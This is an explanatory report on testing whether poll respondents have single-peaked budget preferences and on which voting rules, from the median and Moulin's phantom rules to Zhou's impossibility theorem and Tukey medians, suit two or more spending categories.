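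The benchmark comes from the study of revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces it to Gary Becker, who in 1962 considered consumers choosing at random from what they could afford. In 1987 Stephen Bronars used this idea to measure a test's power as the chance that uniformly random choices fail it. By this measure, a pass mark of nine out of ten has a power of 98.9%.

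Some tests in this literature are much worse at screening out random answers. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), which studies whether people make several decisions together or one at a time, reports that random choices pass one of its tests 9.1% of the time with no errors allowed, 25.6% with one and 40.5% with two. Each allowed error makes a pass less informative, so the pollster should fix the number of errors allowed in advance.

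A high pass rate means little unless we also know how easy the test is to pass. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, point out that data may satisfy a theory's conditions because the theory is right or because the conditions are so weak that almost anything satisfies them. To tell the two apart, they use a measure that Selten (1991) analysed in *Properties of a measure of predictive success*. Selten defines success as m = r − a, where r is the hit rate (the share of correct predictions) and a is the area (the share of all possible outcomes that the theory allows).

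For the star-shapedness poll with a pass mark of nine, r is 0.75 and a is 0.011, so m is 0.74. If we score single answers instead of people, r is 0.888, the share of answers that favoured the mixture, and a is 0.5, so m is only 0.39. The first m is higher because ten questions are much harder to pass by luck than one, which is a good reason to publish scores by person.

### Slips, and how close the options were

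Respondents have preferences but sometimes click on the wrong option. There are two common ways to model these errors. In a constant-error model, a person makes an error with the same probability on every question. In a closeness-dependent model, errors are more likely when the two options are almost equally good to the person.

Suppose a person's utility depends on how many points are out of place, and the mixture is g points closer to the ideal than q. A standard model in which mistakes are more likely when the options are similarly close to the ideal gives the probability of choosing the mixture as 1/(1 + e^(−0.3g)), where 0.3 sets how sensitive the choice is to g. Over the ten published example questions for the ideal (30, 40, 30), this person makes 1.2 mistakes on average, mostly on questions where g is small. Someone with a 12% chance of error on every question also averages 1.2 mistakes,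 but they are spread evenly across the questions.

| Points between q and the mixture | Slip, constant error | Slip, closeness-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 35% |
| 6 | 12% | 14% |
| 10 | 12% | 5% |
| 15 | 12% | 1% |

Two of the ten questions have a gap of only 2 points, and under the second model they produce about 60% of the mistakes. Choosing q in those questions is almost no evidence about a person's preferences, but a plain count out of ten gives it the same weight as choosing q across a gap of 15 points, which is strong evidence.

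The distance between the two budgets in a question clearly matters to some extent. Amster and colleagues use it to explain why respondents did better on the coordinatewise test than on mixture questions, although coordinatewise single-peakedness is the stronger condition. One person with the ideal (35, 35, 30) saw a mixture question with (30, 45, 25) against (31, 43, 26), an ℓ1 distance of 4. The closest pair the same person saw in the coordinatewise test was (52, 38, 10) against (42, 37, 21), a distance of 22.

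The closeness of the two options can't fully explain why some respondents chose q. Respondents chose the mixture 77% of the time at λ = 0.1 and between 85% and 93% of the time at the other weights, with no steady rise. At weights of 0.5 and above, where the gap between the options is usually wide, they still chose q about one time in ten.

Some of those answers probably came from a few people who were guessing. If all 84 respondents had the same 11.2% chance of slipping on each question, about 26 would have had perfect scores and almost nobody would have scored five or less. In fact 40 had perfect scores. The published distribution lists only 80 people, all with at least six right. If 88.8% of all 840 answers favoured the mixture, that is 746 answers, of which the 80 listed people gave 729. The other four therefore had 17 right out of 40, which looks like guessing. A guesser scores five or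 less 62% of the time, so four such people suggest about six guessers among the 84, or 8%, compared with the 15% implied by the exclusion rate.

When Amster and colleagues compare utility models, they excuse an inconsistent answer if the two options are close together relative to the distance from q to the ideal. The ratio of the two distances must be below a tolerance, which they raise as far as 20%. On a mixture question, this ratio is λ under ℓ1, ℓ2 or any other distance that scales in proportion to λ, since the two options are λ times as far apart as q and the ideal.

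A 20% tolerance therefore covers only the mixture questions with λ = 0.1 and 0.2, regardless of how far apart the two budgets on the screen are. For the ideal (30, 40, 30), q = (0, 100, 0) is paired with the mixture (3, 94, 3) at λ = 0.1, and q = (35, 45, 20) is paired with (32, 42, 26) at λ = 0.6. Both pairs are 6 points apart, but a mistake is tolerated only on the first. For mixture questions, it would be better to set the tolerance in points.

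### A respondent who just prefers even splits

Random choice is an easy benchmark to beat. It would be more worrying if a person could score well by following a simple rule unrelated to their stated ideal. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* notes that a simple alternative to rational choice is hard to specify in general, but the popularity of equal shares suggests that here it could be always picking the more even split. Amster and colleagues don't test this explanation, and the calculations that follow are not theirs.

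We can start with their own example list and measure the unevenness of each pair by the gap between its largest and smallest categories.

| λ | Random allocation q | Gap in q | Mixture | Gap in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (20, 60, 20) | 40 | (21, 58, 21) | 37 |
| 0.2 | (25, 35, 40) | 15 | (26, 36, 38) | 12 |
| 0.3 | (40, 20, 40) | 20 | (37, 26, 37) | 11 |
| 0.4 | (10, 70, 20) | 60 | (18, 58, 24) | 40 |
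| 0.5 | (50, 30, 20) | 30 | (40, 35, 25) | 15 |
| 0.5 | (60, 15, 25) | 45 | (45, 27.5, 27.5) | 17.5 |
| 0.6 | (35, 45, 20) | 25 | (32, 42, 26) | 16 |
| 0.7 | (40, 50, 10) | 40 | (33, 43, 24) | 19 |
| 0.8 | (20, 40, 40) | 20 | (28, 40, 32) | 12 |
| 0.9 | (45, 25, 30) | 20 | (31.5, 38.5, 30) | 8.5 |

The mixture is more even every time, so a person who ignores their ideal and always picks the more even budget scores ten out of ten.

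The list came out this way because the ideal (30, 40, 30) is close to an even split, so a step towards it from almost anywhere is also a step towards evenness. Let c be the even split, let D be the ℓ2 distance from c to the ideal p, and measure unevenness by ℓ2 distance from c. Then the mixture is less even than q only when q lies inside a circle of radius D/(2 − λ), whose centre is on the line from c to p, at a distance of D(1 − λ)/(2 − λ) from c. When the ideal is near c, the circle is small, and a random q rarely lands in it.

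The next table gives the results for the three most common ideals, assuming exact mixtures and a q that is equally likely to be any allocation. The last column also assumes that the alternative in each attention check is chosen the same way.

| Ideal | Average score out of ten | Chance of at least nine | Chance of passing both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| (40, 30, 30) | 9.9 | 99% | 95% |
| (50, 25, 25) | 9.3 | 84% | 72% |
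| (60, 20, 20) | 8.1 | 41% | 38% |

For the largest group of respondents, following the evenness rule almost guarantees a pass. Selten's measure of success is the hit rate minus the area, which is the pass rate of whatever respondents are compared against. With a pass mark of nine, the area is 0.011 for coin-tossers but 0.99 for people at (40, 30, 30) who follow the evenness rule. Measured against that rule, even a perfect hit rate would give a success of only about 0.01.

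A method of drawing q that produces more allocations near the middle of the triangle would lower these figures.

A preference for even splits is star-shaped, with its peak at the even split. So even if many respondents favored even splits, their preferences might still be single-peaked, but around a different point from the ideal they entered. The difference hardly matters for someone who entered (35, 35, 30), but it matters a great deal for someone who entered (60, 20, 20), because a voting rule would use that entry as their ballot.

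Questions that separate the two explanations are easy to write for lopsided ideals. If the ideal is (60, 20, 20), q is (35, 35, 30) and λ is 0.4, the mixture is (45, 29, 26). A person with star-shaped preferences around the stated ideal chooses the mixture, and a person who likes even splits chooses q. The options are 10 points apart, so a slip is not very likely. To get more such questions, the pollster can draw q from inside the circle. About 19% of uniformly random questions for this ideal also separate the explanations, so anyone with the raw answers could score them separately without a new poll.

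For the ideal (40, 30, 30), only about 1% of random questions separate the two explanations. At λ = 0.5, the options in such a question differ by at most 4.4 points, and many people are close to guessing when the gap is that small. Ruling out the evenness explanation therefore requires relying mostly on respondents whose ideals are far from an equal split.

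## Choosing a voting rule for two categories

A poll may show that most people have single-peaked preferences without showing how each of them weighs spending too much on a category against spending too little. With two categories, a designer can choose a voting rule without knowing this. One rule produces a result that wins every majority vote, and a family of rules is strategyproof. All of them need only each voter's ideal share for one category.

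### The median beats every other split

The five residents who divide a surplus between a clinic and road repairs have ideal clinic shares of 20, 30, 40, 70 and 100, so the median, or middle ballot, is 40. If someone proposes 35 instead, the residents at 40, 70 and 100 prefer 40, because 35 is farther below their ideals. If someone proposes 45, the residents at 20, 30 and 40 prefer 40. Either way, 40 wins with at least three of the five votes.

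Duncan Black showed that this works for any odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences. The median voter and everyone who wants to spend more outvote a proposal to spend less than the median, and the median voter and everyone who wants to spend less outvote a proposal to spend more. An even number of voters has two middle ballots. If the resident at 100 stays home, these are 30 and 40, and a vote between them ends in a 2–2 tie. Weymark (2011) notes in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* that Black let one of the voters break such ties.

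The argument doesn't depend on how people compare a share below their ideal with one above it, but it is weaker if some people like a range of shares equally. A majority of all voters still like the median at least as much as any other split, but the median can lose if indifferent voters abstain. For example, if the residents at 70 and 100 don't care whether the clinic gets 35 or 40 and abstain, 35 beats 40 by 2–1.

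### Why misreporting to the median doesn't pay

Suppose the town adopts the median ballot instead of holding a series of majority votes. The resident at 70 would like more than 40 for the clinic. Reporting 100 changes nothing, because the middle ballot is still 40. Reporting less than 40 moves the result further from 70 (a report of 0 lowers it to 30). The residents at 20 and 30 want less than 40, but a false report from either of them can only raise the result or leave it unchanged. The resident at 40 already has the ideal result.

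Groups can't gain by misreporting either. To push the result above 40, at least one of the residents at 20, 30 and 40 has to report more than 40, and that resident ends up worse off. Unlike the average, the median protects against misreporting by both individuals and groups, a property Vlek lists among the consequences of Black's theorem.

### Adding fixed votes to the ballots

The plain median is one of many strategyproof rules. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, found the others by adding fixed votes to the real ones and taking the median of them all. Border and Jordan described the fixed votes as the ballots of "phantom" voters. The designer chooses these ballots before anyone votes, and a real voter can't change them any more than he or she can change other voters' ballots, so the argument against misreporting still applies.

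With n voters, the general rule has n + 1 phantoms, so the total number of voters and phantoms is odd. With five residents there are six phantoms, and different placements give very different rules.

| Six phantoms | Result for 20, 30, 40, 70, 100 | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100 | 40 | Takes the plain median |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 | 30 | Takes the largest share that at least four of the five residents want the clinic to reach |
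| 0, 35, 35, 35, 35, 100 | 35 | Keeps a current share of 35 unless all residents want more or all want less |
| 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | Ignores the ballots |

Moulin's theorem covers rules that use only the ideals and treat all voters alike. Such a rule is strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences exactly when it is the median of the ballots and n + 1 phantoms. If the rule must also be efficient, meaning that no other split is at least as good for everybody and better for somebody, one phantom must be at 0 and one at 100. Those two cancel out, leaving n − 1 phantoms that can affect the result. The last rule in the table is inefficient because it returns 50 even when all five residents want 80.

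Some strategyproof rules treat voters differently, for instance by letting one resident decide alone. Weymark describes these rules with one fixed number for every subset of the voters, so a rule for five residents has 32 numbers.

### Dividing the money in proportion

Suppose three residents want nothing for the clinic and two want it to get the whole surplus. The median of 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100 is 0, so two fifths of the town get nothing they asked for. Freeman and colleagues give a starker case, in which 100 voters want everything for one category and 99 want everything for the other. Under the median, the entire budget goes to the category the 100 prefer.

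They call a rule proportional if each category's share of the money equals its share of the voters whenever each voter wants the whole budget to go to one category. For the five residents, that means 40 for the clinic. The average is proportional, but voters can manipulate it. The requirement is weak because it doesn't apply to any election in which even one voter wants a mixture.

The uniform phantom rule is both proportional and strategyproof. It spaces the phantoms evenly, at 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, as fractions of the budget. With five residents they are at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Adding the ballots 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100 gives eleven numbers:

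0, 0, 0, 0, 20, **40**, 60, 80, 100, 100, 100

The sixth is the median, so the clinic gets 40.

A quicker way to find the result by hand is to look for the largest share x such that at least x% of voters want the clinic to get x or more. For the ideals 20, 30, 40, 70 and 100, 60% of voters want at least 40 and only 40% want more, so the result is 40.

| Ideals | Average | Median | Uniform phantom rule |
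|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40, 70, 100 | 52 | 40 | 40 |
| 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 0, 0, 0, 50, 50 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| 60, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 72 | 70 | 60 |

The third row has the same result as the second, although nobody in it wants more than 50. This is a drawback of strategyproofness. If a ballot of 100 raised the result more than a ballot of 50 did, the residents who want 50 would have a reason to exaggerate. In the last row everyone wants at least 60 and the result is exactly 60, because there are more phantoms below 60 than above it, which lowers the result.

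Freeman and colleagues report a result by Caragiannis and others that no other placement of phantoms stays as close to the average in the worst case. With two categories, the result is never more than 25 points from the average. The difference reaches 25 when half the voters want 0 and half want 50, because the result is 50 and the average is 25. The median can be almost 50 points from the average, as in the example with 100 voters against 99.

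The uniform phantom rule is also less sensitive to a single ballot. One ballot can move its result by at most 1/n of the budget, or 0.02 percentage points among 5,000 voters. Under the median, one voter who changes sides in the 100-against-99 election moves the whole budget from one category to the other.

However, a proportional result can lose a majority vote. The three residents who want nothing for the clinic are a majority, and they prefer 0 to 40. If the council can amend the result by majority vote, a share of 40 probably won't last. The median is also better for minimising the total distance between the result and people's ideals, which is 200 points at a share of 0 and 240 at 40. The uniform phantom rule makes more sense when the town thinks a minority has a claim to some of the money.

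### Why the uniform phantom rule is the only one

Only one rule is both strategyproof and proportional. The reason is easiest to see in a proof by Brandt and colleagues, which also assumes that the rule is continuous, meaning that small changes in the ballots cause only small changes in the result.

1. Fix everyone's ballot except one. By continuity, the results that the remaining voter can bring about form an unbroken interval. A strategyproof rule must give this voter the point in the interval that is nearest to his or her ideal.
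2. If a voter's ideal is below the result, the result is therefore the bottom of that voter's interval, and a report of 0 would leave it unchanged. By the same reasoning, a voter above the result could report 100. With some extra work for voters whose ideal equals the result, it follows that the rule's results for ballots of only 0 and 100 determine its results for all ballots.
3. Proportionality fixes the results for ballots of only 0 and 100. If k of the n voters report 100, the clinic must get k/n of the budget. The uniform phantom rule does this, so every other rule that meets the conditions has to agree with it everywhere.

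The same steps prove Moulin's theorem for continuous rules. If the rule treats voters alike, then when k voters report 100 and the rest report 0, the result depends only on k. The result for each k is the position of one phantom.

Three versions of the uniqueness result differ in what they assume:

- Freeman and colleagues assume that voters rank budgets by ℓ1 distance, and that the rule is continuous and treats all voters alike.
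- Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, need neither of those conditions on the rule, but it has to be strategyproof for every single-peaked preference.
- Brandt and colleagues let the designer restrict voters to any smaller class of single-peaked preferences, provided the class has at least one preference for each possible ideal. The rule must be continuous and use only the ideals. It need not treat voters alike, because proportionality already settles that.

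The last version assumes that everyone judges a budget by its distance from their ideal. Brandt and colleagues show that this assumption gives a designer no additional continuous rules to choose from, even though a rule then has fewer kinds of voter to withstand.

Assuming that voters' preferences are symmetric allows more strategyproof rules if the rules need not be continuous. *On strategy-proofness and symmetric single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2011) studies voters who like two shares equally when both are equally far from their ideal, and shows that some generalised medians with jumps added are strategyproof for these voters.

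A town creates such jumps whenever it rounds the result. Suppose it uses the uniform phantom rule, rounds to the nearest 10, and gets ballots of 20, 30, 44, 70 and 100. The unrounded result is 44, so the clinic gets 40. If the resident at 44 prefers results closer to 44, 40 is the best available result. But if that resident minds underfunding the clinic much more than overfunding it, they would rather have 50 and can get it by reporting 46, even though their preferences are still single-peaked.

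The town can avoid this by rounding earlier. If the ballot accepts only multiples of 10 and every phantom is a multiple of 10, the median is also a multiple of 10. Weymark proves that Moulin's theorems hold for any set of permitted shares, so the rule is strategyproof for everyone whose preferences over those shares are single-peaked. With five residents, the phantoms are already multiples of 10. With most other numbers of voters, the designer has to move some phantoms by up to 5 points, and the rule is then proportional only to within 5 points.

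### When some voters are not single-peaked

The argument that a voter can't gain by misreporting depends only on that voter's own preference. The other ballots can be honest, dishonest or random. So if three quarters of an electorate have single-peaked preferences, those voters have no reason to misreport under the median or any other generalised median, whatever the remaining quarter do.

Dana, who wants 50 for the clinic but thinks any clinic money below 40 is wasted, is in the remaining quarter. Suppose the town uses the uniform phantom rule and the other four residents report 0, 0, 20 and 30. If Dana honestly reports 50, the result is 30, which is too little to pay for a doctor. If she reports 0, the result is 20, which wastes less. The resident who reported 30 now gets less clinic money than before, but can't improve the result by changing the report, since even a report of 100 would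 leave it at 20.

Dana doesn't always gain by lying. Her ballot can move the result only within some interval, and an honest report gets her the point in that interval nearest to 50. That is her best option whenever the interval reaches 40 or more. Only when the whole interval lies below 40 does she prefer its lowest point, which gives her a reason to lie.

In a large electorate, one voter like Dana makes little difference under the uniform phantom rule, but many of them can make the result bad for everybody. Suppose 70 of 100 voters want nothing for the clinic and 30 are like Dana. Honest ballots give the clinic 30, so the town pays for a clinic without a doctor. All 100 voters would rather spend nothing on it, which is what the plain median would have chosen. The uniform phantom rule is efficient when all voters have single-peaked preferences, but the 30 voters like Dana don't.

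Black's result is more fragile because it depends on votes across the whole electorate. Suppose Dana's ideal is 50 and the other residents' ideals are 0, 20, 30 and 70, so the median is 30. If someone proposes 29, the median loses 3–2, because the residents at 0 and 20 vote for 29 and so does Dana, since it wastes less money. The median can still beat more distant proposals. If everyone but Dana judges by distance, 30 beats 0 by 3–2, because the resident at 20 now votes for 30. A poll that finds mostly single-peaked voters is therefore little help in judging whether the median would win every vote, unless it also shows where the other voters' ideals lie and what they prefer.

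A voter's preference needs a single peak only over the results that the voter can affect, so the town can solve Dana's problem by limiting the permitted shares. *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes* (Barberà, Massó and Neme, 1999) identifies the largest sets of preferences that keep a given generalised median strategyproof, and shows that they depend on how much power the rule gives each voter. If the town knows that a clinic needs 40 to hire a doctor, it can permit only 0 and shares from 40 to 100. Dana prefers 40 to 0 and 50 to 40, so her preference over the permitted shares has a single peak and she can safely report 50.

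The designer then has to move every phantom between 0 and 40 to one end or the other. In the electorate of 100, moving those below 20 to 0 and the rest to 40 keeps the clinic open whenever at least 20 voters want it. The 30 voters like Dana would then get a clinic with a doctor, and the other 70 would pay 40 for something they don't want. A voter whose ideal is 20 has to choose between 0 and 40 on the ballot. The remedy also depends on voters agreeing about the minimum. Someone who thinks a clinic needs 60 to be any use would still have two peaks, one at 0 and one at 60 or above.

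## What single-peakedness alone allows with three or more categories

With two categories, one number describes the whole budget. If the median share for the clinic is 40, the median share for the roads is 60, and the two medians always add up to 100. Suppose the town also wants a library, and three residents write down their ideal budgets.

| Resident | Clinic | Roads | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
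| Lea | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Tom | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Ida | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| Median | 20 | 30 | 20 |

Each resident spends the whole surplus, but the medians add up to only 70. With other ballots, the medians add up to too much. The ideals (50, 50, 0), (50, 0, 50) and (0, 50, 50) have a median of 50 in every category, for a total of 150.

The town could scale the medians up to sum to 100, which gives (28.6, 42.9, 28.6), but this rule is not strategyproof. If Lea reports (60, 20, 20), all three medians become 20 and each category gets a third. Her ℓ1 distance from the result falls from 62.9 to 53.3, and she also gains if she judges by ℓ2 distance or Leontief utility.

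Alternatively, the town could use the medians for two categories and give the third whatever remains. With an odd number of voters, the two medians never exceed the budget. More than half of the voters want at least the median for each category, so at least one voter wants at least the median for both, and that voter's amounts fit within the budget. But the result depends on which category takes the remainder: it is (50, 30, 20) if the clinic does, (20, 60, 20) if the roads do and (20, 30, 50) if the library does.

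Suppose the library does. Lea can't raise the clinic above 20, because the other two ballots keep the median there. But if she reports (50, 50, 0), the median for the roads rises from 30 to 50 and the result becomes (20, 50, 30). The roads now get 20 points more than she wants, while the library's excess falls by 20. The two changes cancel out in ℓ1 distance, but the ℓ2 distance from her ideal budget falls from 56.6 to 49.0. ℓ2 preferences are coordinatewise single-peaked, peak-linear and strictly convex, so even a voter whose preferences meet every definition of single-peakedness in this report can have a reason to lie.

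### Majority votes that go round in circles

Majority voting also fails, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose each of three residents wants the whole surplus for a different category and judges budgets by ℓ1 distance. Each then ranks budgets by how much their own category gets. Take the budgets A = (55, 45, 0), B = (0, 55, 45) and C = (45, 0, 55). The clinic and roads supporters prefer A to C, the clinic and library supporters prefer C to B, and the roads and library supporters prefer B to A. All six formulas compared earlier rank these three budgets the same way for each resident, so the cycle does not depend on ℓ1.

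Every other budget also loses to some proposal. At least one category has some money, and a proposal to take a little of it and divide it between the other two categories wins 2–1.

Moderate ideals don't prevent this. Let the ideals be (60, 20, 20), (20, 60, 20) and (20, 20, 60), with ℓ1 preferences again. The town starts from an even split and votes on four proposals in turn, each against the current winner. The table gives each resident's distance from each budget.

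| Budget | Clinic-leaning resident | Roads-leaning resident | Library-leaning resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 53.3 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| (45, 45, 10) | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| (65, 5, 30) | 30 | 110 | 90 |
| (0, 40, 60) | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| (50, 50, 0) | 60 | 60 | 120 |

Every proposal beats the one before it 2–1, yet all three residents like the last budget less than the even split they started with. The result depends on who chooses the proposals and their order. Nehring and Puppe (2022), in *Condorcet Solutions in Frugal Models of Budget Allocation*, cite Richard McKelvey's 1979 theorem that, with three or more categories, almost any budget can be the final winner of a series of sincere majority votes, given a suitable agenda.

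### Zhou's theorem

A town might accept a budget that could lose a majority vote if the voting rule were strategyproof, meaning that it gave voters no reason to lie. *Impossibility of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods* (Zhou, 1991) shows that if voters may have any continuous and convex preferences, and a rule's possible results span two or more dimensions, then the rule can be strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter always gets their favorite of the available results. The splits of a budget among three categories span two dimensions, so a strategyproof rule that isn't a dictatorship requires either knowing more about the voters' preferences or restricting the possible results. For example, a rule that always gave the library 20 would produce results along a line, so the theorem would not apply to it.

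The theorem covers rules that collect complete preferences as well as rules that collect only ideals. Brandt and colleagues note that it holds even when all preferences are quadratic. With three categories, a person with quadratic preferences is indifferent among budgets on an ellipse around their ideal.

When all ballots but one are fixed, the remaining voter can bring about only certain budgets. With two categories and a continuous rule, these budgets form an interval, and the voter's favorite among them depends only on the voter's ideal. With three categories, they can form an area, and the favorite can also depend on how the voter compares budgets away from the ideal. Suppose the other ballots guarantee the library, the third category, at least 50, and the voter's ideal is (60, 30, 10). The best reachable budget is (40, 10, 50) under ℓ2 preferences and (33.3, 16.7, 50) under Leontief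 utility. A rule that uses only ideals must choose the same budget for both kinds of voter, so at least one of them may gain by misreporting.

Moreno (1999), in *Strategy-proof allocation mechanisms for pure public goods economies when preferences are monotonic*, proves a related theorem. The proof shows that once one voter has reported, either that voter's favourite is the only possible result, which makes the voter a dictator, or every result is still possible, which means the voter has no influence. Moreno assumes that voters always want more of every public good, but this does not help to rank two budgets that both spend all the money, because neither gives more to every category.

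Strategyproofness is harder to achieve for a wider class of preferences because no voter with any preference in the class can have a reason to lie. Under the rule that gives the library the remainder, voters with ℓ1 preferences never gain by misreporting, but Lea, who has ℓ2 preferences, did. A town that knew all its voters had ℓ1 preferences could use this rule without giving anyone a reason to lie.

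Every quadratic preference is strictly convex and therefore star-shaped, so a rule that is strategyproof for all star-shaped preferences is also strategyproof for all quadratic ones. By Zhou's theorem, such a rule is either a dictatorship or has outcomes that all lie on a line. Mixture questions test only for star-shapedness, so they cannot justify calling any other rule strategyproof.

Star-shapedness doesn't rule out misreporting, even when a rule chooses only among budgets on a line. Suppose the town fixes the roads at 20 and takes the median of the residents' favourite clinic shares under that constraint. The person with the ideal (40, 30, 30) who judges budgets by adding up the square roots of the gaps has star-shaped preferences but two peaks along this line, at (50, 20, 30) and (40, 20, 40). This voter can have the same reason to misreport as Dana, who thought a small clinic budget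 worse than none.

Coordinatewise single-peakedness is a narrower assumption, and Zhou's theorem does not settle that case because many quadratic preferences violate the condition. Narrowing the class of preferences does not always rule out dictatorship, though. Zhou's theorem relies on a rich set of preferences, but *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers* (2026) proves a dictatorship result for a much more specific set when the possible outcomes form a curved boundary. The budget triangle is flat, so that result does not apply to it directly.

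### Why Border and Jordan's rules need a flexible total

Border and Jordan reached a more positive conclusion for several categories. Their model has no fixed total, as if the town could set each service's budget independently and raise whatever taxes it needed. They assume star-shaped, separable preferences, so what a voter wants for one category doesn't depend on the others. They also require the rule to choose any ideal that all voters share.

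Under these conditions, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it consists of a separate strategyproof rule for each category. The amount for the clinic then depends only on the voters' ideal amounts for the clinic. Border and Jordan prove that such a rule uses only the voters' ideals, which Moulin assumed in his theorem for a single category.

Each category can have its own rule. Border and Jordan's examples of rules for a single quantity include one used by the Iranian Consortium, a group of oil companies that had to agree on annual output. From 1954 it set output at the highest level that members holding at least 70% of the shares had voted to reach or exceed.

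In this model the three medians for Lea, Tom and Ida are a valid result, and the town spends 70. The rule is strategyproof but not always efficient. For example, if the residents judge budgets by the sum of squared gaps, all three prefer (25, 31, 25) to (20, 30, 20).

Brandt and colleagues point out that the result does not carry over to budgets, because it needs the full space of alternatives. With a fixed total, raising one amount means lowering another, so no two budgets can differ in just one category, which undermines separability. If the library gets whatever is left, every extra point for the roads comes out of the library, and a voter who cares how far both are from her ideal may want to change the clinic's share to compensate.

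Suppose Ines decides the clinic's share, Karl decides the roads' share and the library gets the rest. Ines has ℓ2 preferences and the ideal (40, 30, 30), and Karl's ideal is (20, 50, 30). If both are honest, the result is (40, 50, 10). Ines would rather split the library's 20-point shortfall between the clinic and the library, so she reports 30 for the clinic and gets (30, 50, 20).

The town could ask for her full preferences and work out her best clinic share itself for whatever roads share Karl chooses. The clinic then loses half a point for every extra point Karl gives the roads, so he can lower the clinic's share by reporting a higher roads share than he wants. Suppose his disutility is the sum of the squared gaps between the result and his ideal budget, with the clinic's counted four times. An honest report of 50 gives (30, 50, 20) and a disutility of 500. Reporting 56 gives (27, 56,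 17) and lowers his disutility to 401.

Border and Jordan use the same reasoning to prove that if voters may have any quadratic preferences with links between categories up to some limit, however small, every strategyproof rule that respects unanimity is a dictatorship. Their 1981 working paper lists the case where feasible outcomes are limited as an open problem.

### Choosing a budget from ideals alone

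Nehring and Puppe (2024) accept that some voters will be able to gain by lying. In *Multi-Dimensional Social Choice under Frugal Information*, they ask which budget has the best claim to win majority comparisons when the town knows only each voter's ideal budget and that preferences are convex.

Budget x beats budget y if x has more guaranteed support, which is the smallest number of voters who could prefer it to the other budget, given everything the town considers possible. A budget that beats or ties every other is an "ex-ante Condorcet winner", named after the French mathematician who argued for choosing the option that beats every other in a majority vote.

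When the town's beliefs involve probabilities, Nehring and Puppe compare options by their expected number of supporters, not their chance of winning. Suppose there are three voters. With probability 2/5, all three prefer y to x. With probability 3/5, only one does, and each voter is equally likely to be that one. Then x wins a majority vote with probability 3/5, although each voter prefers y with probability 3/5. The expected number of supporters is 1.8 for y and 1.2 for x, so Nehring and Puppe's criterion favours y.

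Convexity alone is a poor basis for choosing a budget. Unless a voter's ideal lies on the same straight line as budgets x and y, a convex preference with that ideal could favour either one. A budget's only guaranteed supporters are therefore usually the voters who named it as their ideal, so the budget named by the most voters wins. If 100 voters have 100 different ideals close to an even split and two voters want everything for the library, (0, 0, 100) wins. This result assumes that no three ideals lie on one line, which will often be false for real ballots in round numbers.

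Nehring and Puppe avoid this outcome by adding two assumptions. Preferences are quadratic, and the town has no reason to expect people with different ideals to trade off categories differently. Under these assumptions a winner always exists, and it is a Tukey median, meaning a budget with the greatest depth. A budget's depth is the smallest number of ideals that any straight line through it leaves on one side, counting ideals on the line. With two categories, the Tukey median is the ordinary median.

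The table adapts an example from their 2022 paper, with two districts of ten voters each. The categories are ordered clinic, roads, library.

| Ideal | Voters in the north | Voters in the south | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 50, 0) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| (50, 0, 50) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (100, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 50, 50) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Tukey median** | (50, 50, 0) | (50, 50, 0) | (50, 25, 25) |
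| **Smallest total ℓ1 distance** | (50, 50, 0) | (50, 50, 0) | (50, 50, 0) |

In the whole town, (50, 25, 25) has a depth of 9 and (50, 50, 0) has a depth of 8. The six voters at (50, 0, 50) must prefer (50, 25, 25), because it lies on the straight line from (50, 50, 0) to their ideal. The voters at (100, 0, 0) and (0, 50, 50) are on opposite sides of that line, so if voters share the same trade-offs, at least one of these groups must also prefer (50, 25, 25). It therefore has at least nine supporters, and (50, 50, 0) has at most eight.

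The last row of the table uses a different assumption from the 2022 paper, which Nehring and Puppe call separable convexity. If a person would oppose moving money from the clinic to the roads at one budget, they also oppose it at any budget where the clinic has no more and the roads have no less. Under this assumption, the budgets with the smallest total ℓ1 distance from the ideals are the ones that win or tie against every budget one small transfer away. There may still be no budget that beats all others.

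This second result is easier to connect to a poll. It uses only the rankings that coordinatewise single-peakedness implies from a voter's ideal, so it also applies to voters who are coordinatewise single-peaked but not convex, such as the person who adds up square roots. Near/far questions, unlike mixture questions, test the assumption directly.

The two approaches give different budgets for the same 20 ballots, and neither narrows the choice much when there are very few voters. For Lea, Tom and Ida, every budget in the triangle formed by their ideal budgets is a Tukey median, and every way of distributing the 30 points missing from the medians gives the same total ℓ1 distance.

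### What the ideals-only approach gives up

In the example, each district chooses (50, 50, 0) on its own, but the Tukey median moves 25 points to the library when they vote together. Nehring and Puppe defend this by arguing that ballots in one district are evidence about how people in the other rank budgets. A council may find it hard to persuade both districts with that argument. Minimising total ℓ1 distance avoids the problem, because a budget that is best for each district is also best for the two combined.

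Neither method is proportional. If 40% of voters want everything for the clinic, 35% for the roads and 25% for the library, both methods give the clinic the whole budget. Under any of the six formulas compared earlier, 60% of voters would prefer (80, 10, 10). The Tukey median still gives the clinic everything because the town's beliefs don't rule out roads supporters who dislike the library so much that they would rather the clinic had the whole budget. The Tukey median does protect large majorities. With three categories, if more than two thirds of voters want at least 40 for the clinic, the clinic gets at least 40.

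A ballot that contains only an ideal can't show how much a voter minds each kind of departure from it. Behrens and Swierczek (2025), in *Multi-dimensional voting beyond peak-preferences*, would let voters submit a series of nested sets of budgets, the innermost containing all their equally good favourites. Voters could then express indifference and show which categories matter to them. Nehring and Puppe consider it very demanding for voters to report even a single set of favourites.

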